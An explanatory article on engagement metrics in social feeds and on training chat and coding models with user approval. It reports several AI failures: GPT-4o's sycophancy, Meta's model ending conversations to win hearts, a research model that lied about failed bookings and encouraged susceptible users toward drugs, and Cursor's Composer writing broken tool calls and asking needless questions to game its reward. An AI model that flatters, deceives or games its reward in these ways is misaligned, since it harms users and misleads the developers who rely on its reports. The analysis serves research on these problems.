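Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Tests on civic and health information showed that this reduced false content, and the company made the change for those subjects in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other subjects if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the same proxy the change was meant to repair.

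It is unclear how much anger the change caused. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) argues that the 2018 change may have increased ideological segregation and the spread of low-quality news, but bases this partly on earlier findings about polarized language. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negativity reduced reactions and comments on news posts across six countries and had no effect on how often people shared the posts. The effects varied widely between outlets, so a party could still be right that attacks worked with its own followers.

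Facebook later began showing less news and politics in general. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined 5.2 million posts from 40 US news organizations and concluded that changes to the feed had substantially reduced their visibility. Reactions to sports, entertainment and retail pages did not fall similarly. Showing less news limits the damage from a poor measure of its value, but people who want news also see less of it.

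### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Internal documents can't separate what an algorithm adds from what users chose when they followed an account. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

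The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

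Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their tweets. But the political tweets it selected were ones that users said they wanted less. Across all subjects, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selections, so engagement was still of some use as a guide to what they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person by choosing the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the algorithm's feed. Most of that improvement came from removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers felt no better about their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random,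 they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

This third feed is a rough preview of what a platform could do with millions of tweets, because it drew on only twenty per person, half of them already selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study covered a single point in time.

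Showing users less hostility may not reduce engagement much. In the ten-day experiment on X during the presidential campaign, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* found that moving hostile posts down made people about five points less angry while they used the feed. How often they reshared and favourited posts didn't change significantly. A larger study might detect a drop, but it would probably be small.

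### When people keep watching against their own wishes

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person as having an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as what the person actually wants. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away.

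The person goes through a feed one item at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to impulse and the person moves on to the next one without thinking. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q. While that interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W. The considered self enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average. Impulse then keeps the person there for another p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing to the considered self and cost W each. The average length T and net value S of a visit are therefore

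T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the person stays away. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1, with rounded results.

| | p | q | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Content of more lasting interest | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| Content with more impulsive appeal | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more impulsive appeal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

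Both changes lengthen visits from 10 items to 14, but one makes the visit worth more and the other removes most of its value. A platform that records only visit length can't tell the two changes apart. If it keeps increasing p, each A/B test looks like a success until people suddenly quit.

Impulsive appeal isn't always bad, since gripping videos can also be good. Suppose v rises by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. The value of a visit then grows from 5 to 6 as p rises from 0 to 0.5. As p rises further, to about 0.9, visits keep getting longer but their value falls to zero.

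In this model, the platform wants only to make its users happy and earns nothing from their time. It fails because it treats what users do as what they want, so removing the advertising wouldn't solve the problem. The model assumes that people correctly judge what a visit will be worth before they start. Someone too optimistic would keep coming back to a feed that makes them worse off, so even return visits would be a misleading sign. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a little extra data could help a platform learn which kind of content it has.

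### How Google measured learned ad blindness

Poor ads can teach people to ignore all ads, but this learning takes months, so a two-week test mostly misses the effect. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured the effect.

Google assigned browsers, identified by cookies, to two groups. Typically for about three months, one group saw the usual ads and the other saw a changed version, for example with more ads per page. Afterwards both groups saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often users clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. Comparing the groups during the three months wouldn't have isolated this learning, because the immediate effect of extra ads is much larger and changes with the seasons.

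The drawback is that no result arrives until the experiment is over. Google therefore added another group, with different members every day. Each day it drew browsers at random from a large pool that nearly always saw the usual ads, and gave them the changed version for that day only. The long-running group saw the same version on the same day, so a difference in clicks between the two again reflected learning. For ten different changes to the ads, the learned effect followed roughly the same curve,

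U(t) = U_final × (1 − e^(−kt)),

with one learning rate k for all ten.

People became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. *Focus on the Long-term* (Greg Linden, 2022) explains that a page with more ads has to include weaker ones, which lowers the average quality. Showing fewer ads can therefore earn more. Suppose a search engine removes the weaker half of its ads and loses 10% of its clicks at first. A short test would measure only that loss, but if users then become 15% more willing to click, the search engine ends up with 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035 times as many clicks as before.

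Google found strong long-term effects on phones and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this benefited both users and the business. Google also built a model that, much like the surrogate index, predicted learned effects from measures available sooner. It had very little training data by Google's standards, because each data point required an experiment lasting several months. The model covered changes to which ads appeared and how many, and the team found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

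### Ranking for long-term value in 2026

YouTube still trains on proxies and checks them against slower measures. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models do part of this work. One agent proposes changes to the recommender every day, including new definitions of the reward, and scores them on past data. Another chooses the most promising for live tests, where they succeed or fail on "north star" measures of the company's long-term goals.

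In the scoring step, the agent checks how well each model's scores match another outcome, such as whether people watch for a long time. It doesn't compare the models' losses, because that would favour the cruder reward. A model trained to predict only clicks will have a lower loss than one trained to predict clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict. The outcome used for scoring is also a proxy, so the live test is necessary.

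The agent chose from about 100 signals and combinations of signals, and added one for whether the user is actively engaging with content. This raised the main measure for YouTube as a whole by 0.05%, and the measure for the part of the site under test by 0.17%. Another change, to the model's architecture, raised the measure for the part under test by 0.12% but had no significant effect on YouTube as a whole. Wang and colleagues don't name the measures in their results, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is satisfaction rather than extra viewing.

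### The case for engagement measures

Platforms continue to use engagement because more direct data on what users want is scarce. If one viewing in 1,000 produces a survey answer, a new video with 5,000 views has 5,000 recorded watch times and five survey answers. Complaint buttons don't make up for this shortage. In a survey of 300 US adults, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that 44% didn't know YouTube had a "Not interested" button.

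Engagement is also evidence of what users want. According to YouTube, people are on average more satisfied with videos that they like or share. Twitter's users slightly preferred the tweets its algorithm selected overall. Surveys can also mislead, since people may say they want documentaries when they would rather relax with a comedy. The ranking based on stated preferences also removed many opposing views.

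The strongest defence of engagement is that it provides evidence about what users value. YouTube uses its plentiful data on behaviour to predict ratings, which are scarce, so new ratings can reveal when a kind of behaviour stops going along with satisfaction. Facebook's points system fixed the value of a comment in advance, and the company kept defending the points total even after its own surveys had turned negative.

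### Five measures of an agent's work

Developers of coding agents also have to choose a proxy. There is little direct evidence on which measure best predicts good work, so the comparison below is based on how each one works.

| Measure | How it can rise without better work | Independent of the user's impression? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted edits | Code that looks tidy, or many small, safe edits | No |
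| Merged code | Hurried reviewers, or easier tasks | Partly, if someone else reviews it |
| Passing tests | Weakened tests, or code written only to pass them | Yes, if the agent can't change or see the tests |
| Repeat use | Habit, a company contract, or a first attempt that needs fixing | No |
| User ratings | Flattery and confident summaries | No |

Passing tests is the only measure here that a program can check without asking anyone, but tests cover only what somebody thought to test. In August 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests on about 38% of them, but reviewers judged none of those solutions ready to merge as they were. The model was much weaker than current ones, but any model can write code that works and still isn't acceptable. Tests also can't measure how well an agent explains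 something, which is the most common kind of request in *SWE-chat*.

Whether code gets merged also reflects the judgement of a reviewer, who may know the project better than the person who gave the agent the task. This signal is more useful when people review carefully. If the same programmer accepts the edit and merges it a minute later, the merge adds almost no information.

Ratings and acceptances depend on what the user notices. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. A rating from these developers would have rewarded the tools for a speedup that didn't happen. Training on approval can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

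Repeat use is the hardest to interpret. Someone who returns four times may be pleased with the agent or may still be trying to get the same bug fixed. If an agent fixes the bug the first time and explains the cause, that person may not return for a week. Counting requests would favour the worse agent by four to one, much as session length favours feeds that people find hard to stop using. Counting how many separate jobs a user brings over several months would be better, though that number can also stay high because the user's company has a contract for the agent.

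A developer could copy YouTube's method, using expert reviews in place of scarce survey responses. Suppose it pays engineers to review 500 accepted edits, chosen at random from 100,000 whose owners have agreed to this. If 80% are good, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline. The developer could also train a critic on these reviews and collect new ones every few checkpoints. The reviewers should see test results and later bug reports as well as the code, or they will only add a second impression to the user's.

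Google's experiment also transfers well to coding agents. After two groups of programmers have used different checkpoints for three months, the developer could give both groups the same one. If one group then rejects more of the agent's work than the other, those programmers probably learned to distrust the agent while using the earlier checkpoint. If they accept more but also merge more bugs, they may have learned to stop reading the agent's work. Judged by acceptance rate alone, this second change would look like an improvement.

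### Who pays for the extra time

Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020 by selling advertisers its users' attention. Developers of most coding agents charge for subscriptions or usage. Under a flat fee, every extra step uses computing power that the developer pays for and brings in no extra revenue. The developer therefore has a reason to make the agent finish quickly, but also to let it do too little, for example by skipping a slow test that the user won't notice is missing.

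Charging for use gives an agent's provider some of the same incentive as a feed, because more use brings in more revenue. If a customer pays $0.44 per attempt, an agent that needs three attempts brings in $1.32. Competition should limit this, because customers can see the bill. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are more sensitive to prices in money than to the number of ads, which may partly explain why most platforms rely on advertising. A paying customer may therefore react sooner to a wasteful agent than a viewer does to a wasteful feed.

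However, the customer is often an employer, while the feedback comes from its programmers. A programmer may prefer an agent that finishes quickly, while the employer may care more about how easy the code will be to maintain next year. An agent trained only on the programmer's reactions would learn to please the programmer, even if both would have agreed, on reflection, that the slower job was worth the extra time.

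## Chat models trained on user approval

Chatbot users can show approval more directly than people watching a video. ChatGPT replies have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to add a heart. OpenAI and Meta have both trained chat models on these reactions and published the results.

### From a reaction to a reward

The usual way to train a chat model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on paid labellers. A labeller reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, following written guidelines. A reward model then learns to give each reply a score r, so that

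P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

If the reward model scores reply A one point higher than reply B, it predicts that labellers will choose A 73% of the time. Developers then train the chat model to write replies that score highly.

A user normally sees only one reply, so there is no pair to compare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta instead treated hearts like clicks, labeling a reply 1 if the user added a heart and 0 otherwise. A reward model called P[Love] estimates the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten turns of the conversation. It uses the same log loss as Google's click model, and the researchers say recommender systems inspired the approach.

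Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, so Meta raised the share to 10% in the million examples used to train a model that predicts hearts. This makes the predicted probabilities too high, as discarding non-clicks does in an ad system. It probably does little harm here, because the chat model writes four replies at a time and trains on the one with the highest score, which depends only on how the replies rank.

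Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant used by Google engineers and found thumbs on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Thumbs were more common with BlenderBot 3, an earlier Meta chatbot. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports at least one in 19% of conversations. Users' own messages are a richer source of feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. But a model has to interpret those messages, and the simple method Nam and colleagues tried agreed with human judges on only 75% of the turns checked.

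Unlike labellers, who rate whatever comes next in the queue, users choose whether to react to a response. Heart reactions on Meta AI cluster in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot and personal writing. The people who react may also differ from other users. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, mainly to reach those who had given feedback. Over three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. But the researchers recruited through AI forums and a paid survey site, so the survey can't show how people who give feedback differ from ChatGPT's other users.

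### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. When the share of replies that new users marked with a heart was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, though people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often. P[Love] also predicted live results well. Across ten earlier versions of the chat model, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. But none of those versions had been trained directly to raise the score, so the test couldn't show whether P[Love] would stay reliable for a model that was.

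Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and differed only in the weight they gave P[Love]. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
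| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because one enthusiastic user can add many hearts.

Both trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version with the highest weight also reward hacked, meaning it raised the measured reward in ways its designers did not want. It ended conversations for no reason and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish.

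The likely cause is that people often add a heart as they finish a good conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. P[Love] learned to associate hearts with the farewell instead of the conversation that prompted them. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a likely heart only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that saying goodbye too early doesn't increase the model's reward.

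The paper concludes that a company can train on user reactions while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is a reasonable summary of the version with the lower weight, although its safety score also fell. It doesn't fit the version with the headline gain of 28%, whose helpfulness score fell 16%.

The cheerful tone may come with less accurate replies. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so it would not discourage a pleasant mistake. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained models to sound warmer, and errors rose by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief about the answer.

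### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts. The BBC reported that one user said ChatGPT had praised their decision to stop taking medication.

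OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

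Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the main score plus w times the approval score.

| Weight on approval (w) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
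| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

Raising w from 0.2 to 0.4 still leaves the honest reply ahead. A second increase of the same size makes flattery the better strategy.

OpenAI's checks before the launch gave mixed results. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

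The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to get good ratings. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on what users liked or on a fixed set of test questions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

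OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, interpreted this as OpenAI blaming the sycophancy on overtraining on users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI's fuller account more cautiously calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that each of the changes may have played a part and describes thumbs data as "likely amplifying" the shift. It adds that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, without evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports that OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs reward, which would have measured the reward's contribution directly. According to the first account, OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so the update may have changed how it used them rather than introduced them.

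OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of each update. It said it would change how it uses feedback to put much more weight on long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

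### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A general shift towards flattery is fairly easy to notice because it affects every user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that training on approval can also produce behaviour that is harder to detect. They trained small chat models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on feedback from simulated users.

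In each round, the chat model talked to users played by a second language model, which rated the replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples without needing pairs. The updated model produced the next round of conversations, much as a company might keep releasing and retraining a chatbot.

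The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds, it learned to act harmfully when users would approve. It encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model claimed the booking had succeeded. It also agreed with extreme political views.

In a further test, only 2% of the users seeking therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while still giving the others sound advice. The invented approval rates below show why this behavior gets more approval.

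| | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 30% | 60% | 59.4% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 90% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

The model earns the most approval by targeting the few susceptible users. This raises the overall approval rate by only 1.2 points, so a company watching that rate would see a small improvement. The model identified these users from background notes included with their messages. Some notes described the person as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those descriptions.

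The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing standard safety data into each round did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The other remedy used a separate language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chat model went from lying about bookings to the subtler problem of talking users out of making them, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harm, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

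These experiments show what training on approval can do, but not how often it would do so. The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions, so they decided what those users would reward. The booking tool always failed, and in another task, harmful choices reliably led to good experiences. Every simulated conversation got a rating, whereas real users rarely give one. User approval was the only reward in the basic experiments, while Meta and OpenAI combined it with other rewards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge much of this and say that a test on real people would be costly and might be unethical.

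Paid labellers are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them, but it can still learn tricks that work on labellers in general. In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could make a model better at convincing human evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

### What real users reward

Later studies tested parts of this argument on real feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier checked for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of these got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

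Ratings were also above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's judgement in ways they often came to regret. This makes sense, because people can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed. The study can't show how the same users would have rated more careful replies. Severe cases were also rare, with even the most common kind occurring in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary Claude conversations. Still, the study supports the simulations' assumption that some real users reward replies that may harm them.

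Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three sets of human judgements and used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | Paid crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | Public users (Chatbot Arena) |
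|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +1.5 | +8.6 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | −2.3 | +23.4 |

Across all claims, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the public did, and much of that agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The public differed most from the other groups when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The three groups judged different conversations under different instructions, so who was judging may not fully explain the gap.

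Other evidence suggests that human approval is not the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. By the end of the stage in which models imitate example answers, before any training on preferences, sycophancy scores had already reached at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether models are sycophantic even before they learn to follow instructions.)

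This weakens the common claim that RLHF creates sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a cause, because these models did not train on live reactions from their own users. It also fits OpenAI's explanation fairly well. If a model already tends to flatter, other rewards may keep that tendency in check until user approval gets too much weight.

### Compared with clicks and watch time

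Meta and OpenAI have repeated much of the history of engagement measures. The goodbyes from Meta's model resemble the longer videos that YouTube creators made to collect watch time, since both reproduced a feature that was correlated with satisfaction. OpenAI's turn towards long-term satisfaction resembles what YouTube did after its own trouble with watch time.

A thumbs-up is a better measure than a click in one respect, because the person gives it after reading the reply. It is closer to YouTube's star ratings, or to the stated preferences that Milli and colleagues collected from Twitter users. But training on this kind of approval still rewarded flattery. Asking people what they think helps when they regret what they clicked on, but not when they like a reply because they don't know it is wrong.

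The main difference from recommender systems is that a chat model writes the content itself. YouTube's incentives took effect partly through creators who adapted to them, but a single round of training can change how a chat model talks to everyone. The lack of intermediaries also made OpenAI's mistake easier to undo. OpenAI restored the old model in about a day, whereas Facebook couldn't have reversed the habits of publishers and political parties by restoring an old ranking formula.

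A chat model can also tailor its replies to one person. Feeds are personalized too, but they mostly show posts that other people can see, so an evaluator who finds a misleading video can have it demoted for everyone. A harmful chatbot reply may exist in only one private conversation. Information about the user can affect replies even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models.

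Developers can check whether a model targets certain users by sending it the same question with different user profiles and comparing the replies. This test would have exposed the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiment only if the profiles had included the kind of person the model had learned to exploit.

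## Coding assistants trained on production use

Cursor trains its coding assistants on what programmers do with the code, so programmers give feedback without pressing a thumbs-up button. The process differs between Tab, which makes single suggestions, and Composer, the company's agent.

### How Tab learns when to stay silent

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, the kind of training that YouTube used for its REINFORCE recommender. For a policy π with weights θ, the average reward J rises fastest in the direction

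∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a) ],

where s is the state of the code, a is the action that Tab took and R is the reward. Jackson and colleagues estimate the right-hand side from ordinary use. They take the suggestions that Tab showed, calculate how a small change in the weights would have altered the probability of each one, and multiply by the reward.

Suppose a single weight w sets how often Tab shows a certain kind of suggestion, with probability σ(w), currently 60%. The gradient of the log probability of showing it is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Cursor's simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. An acceptance therefore raises the weight by 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, a rejection lowers it by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and showing nothing leaves it unchanged.

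| Chance of acceptance | Average push per showing | Effect on Tab |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.06 | Shows it more often |
| 25% | 0 | No change |
| 10% | −0.06 | Shows it less often |

One acceptance offsets three rejections, so the rewards sum to zero when programmers accept a quarter of the suggestions. This sets the threshold at 25%. More generally, a reward of 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection would set the threshold at c. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

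GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used what looks like a small click model to decide whether to show a suggestion. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that it was a logistic regression with 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. They trained the model that writes the suggestions instead of adding a filter, so that the decision could draw on everything the model had learned about code.

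Even so, Tab is similar to an ad system. Each suggestion is a single decision that the programmer quickly accepts or rejects, and a bad one distracts them only for a moment. Tab also gets enough traffic for Cursor to train only on fresh data, in cycles of two hours or less.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The Tab model that Cursor announced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers used Tab equally often, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. For example, if they accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions (an invented rate), they would accept 303 of the new model's 790, and rejections would fall by 30%, from 700 to 487.

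Better filtering could explain nearly all of the increase in acceptance rate. If the new model had dropped 210 suggestions that nobody wanted and changed nothing else, the rate would have risen by 27%. The remaining percentage point suggests that some of its suggestions were also better, but a small change in how people used Tab could have had the same effect. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether the accepted code was still there a week later.

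These are Cursor's own figures. Behdin and colleagues cite them as evidence for continual learning but did not measure anything themselves. RLinf, a project that makes training software, rebuilt the loop in October 2025 using Continue, an open-source coding assistant. Its version counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, much as an ad system waits before recording a non-click.

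RLinf lacked enough users to test this, so a language model rated the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training on 3,000 Python examples raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9. A model from the same family about twenty times as large scored 6.5. The experiment shows that a small model can learn from one score per suggestion, but it doesn't test Cursor's results. The same language model's ratings supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

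### Composer's five-hour cycle

In each of Composer's five-hour cycles, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from people's sessions with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights, tests the new checkpoint for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy even with on-policy data, so each update needs a large batch.

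Like ByteDance, Cursor faces the problem of moving new weights to the servers. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about the later Composer 2, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Cursor's supplier Fireworks says that a full copy of the model takes up about a terabyte. Not every weight changes at each training step, so the companies send only the differences, which can be 20 times smaller. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and each server pauses for perhaps 30 seconds to load the result.

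Recording propensities is harder than saving the probabilities that the serving machines calculate. The training machines recalculate them and can get different values even with identical weights, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. The problem is worse for Composer 2, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. A tiny difference can switch on a different sub-network, and training might then adjust one that had no part in the original answer. To address this, Cursor records which sub-networks the serving machine used.

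Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people who used Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor published these changes without sample sizes or margins of error. Given the company's traffic, chance is probably not the main worry. If 80% of edits had persisted before, about 7,700 independent edits per arm would be enough for a test to detect a relative rise of 2.28%.

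The first measure, the share of edits that persist, is harder to interpret because an agent can raise it by making fewer risky edits. Suppose an agent makes 80 routine edits, of which 90% persist, and 20 risky ones, of which half persist, so that 82% persist overall. If it asks a question instead of making 10 of the risky edits, the share rises to 86%, although the number of lasting edits falls from 82 to 77. The agent may also look faster, because asking a question takes less time than changing code. At one point in its training, Composer did learn to avoid risky edits by asking questions. The drop in dissatisfied messages is some evidence that Composer improved in other ways, but the results would be easier to interpret alongside the number of edits in each arm.

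### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer's first reward hack exploited a rule about which data to keep. To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, a short instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

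Composer could learn to make broken calls without being rewarded for them. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, and training on each failure makes the steps that led to it less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible steps add up to 1, the alternatives become more likely, including broken calls, which training never penalized. On easy tasks, successful attempts made broken calls less likely, so the habit would have grown mainly on tasks Composer was likely to fail.

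Cursor designed Tab's reward to favor making no suggestion over making one that will probably fail. It accidentally gave Composer a similar option on tasks that Composer was supposed to attempt, because it discarded broken tool calls from training and so never penalized them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

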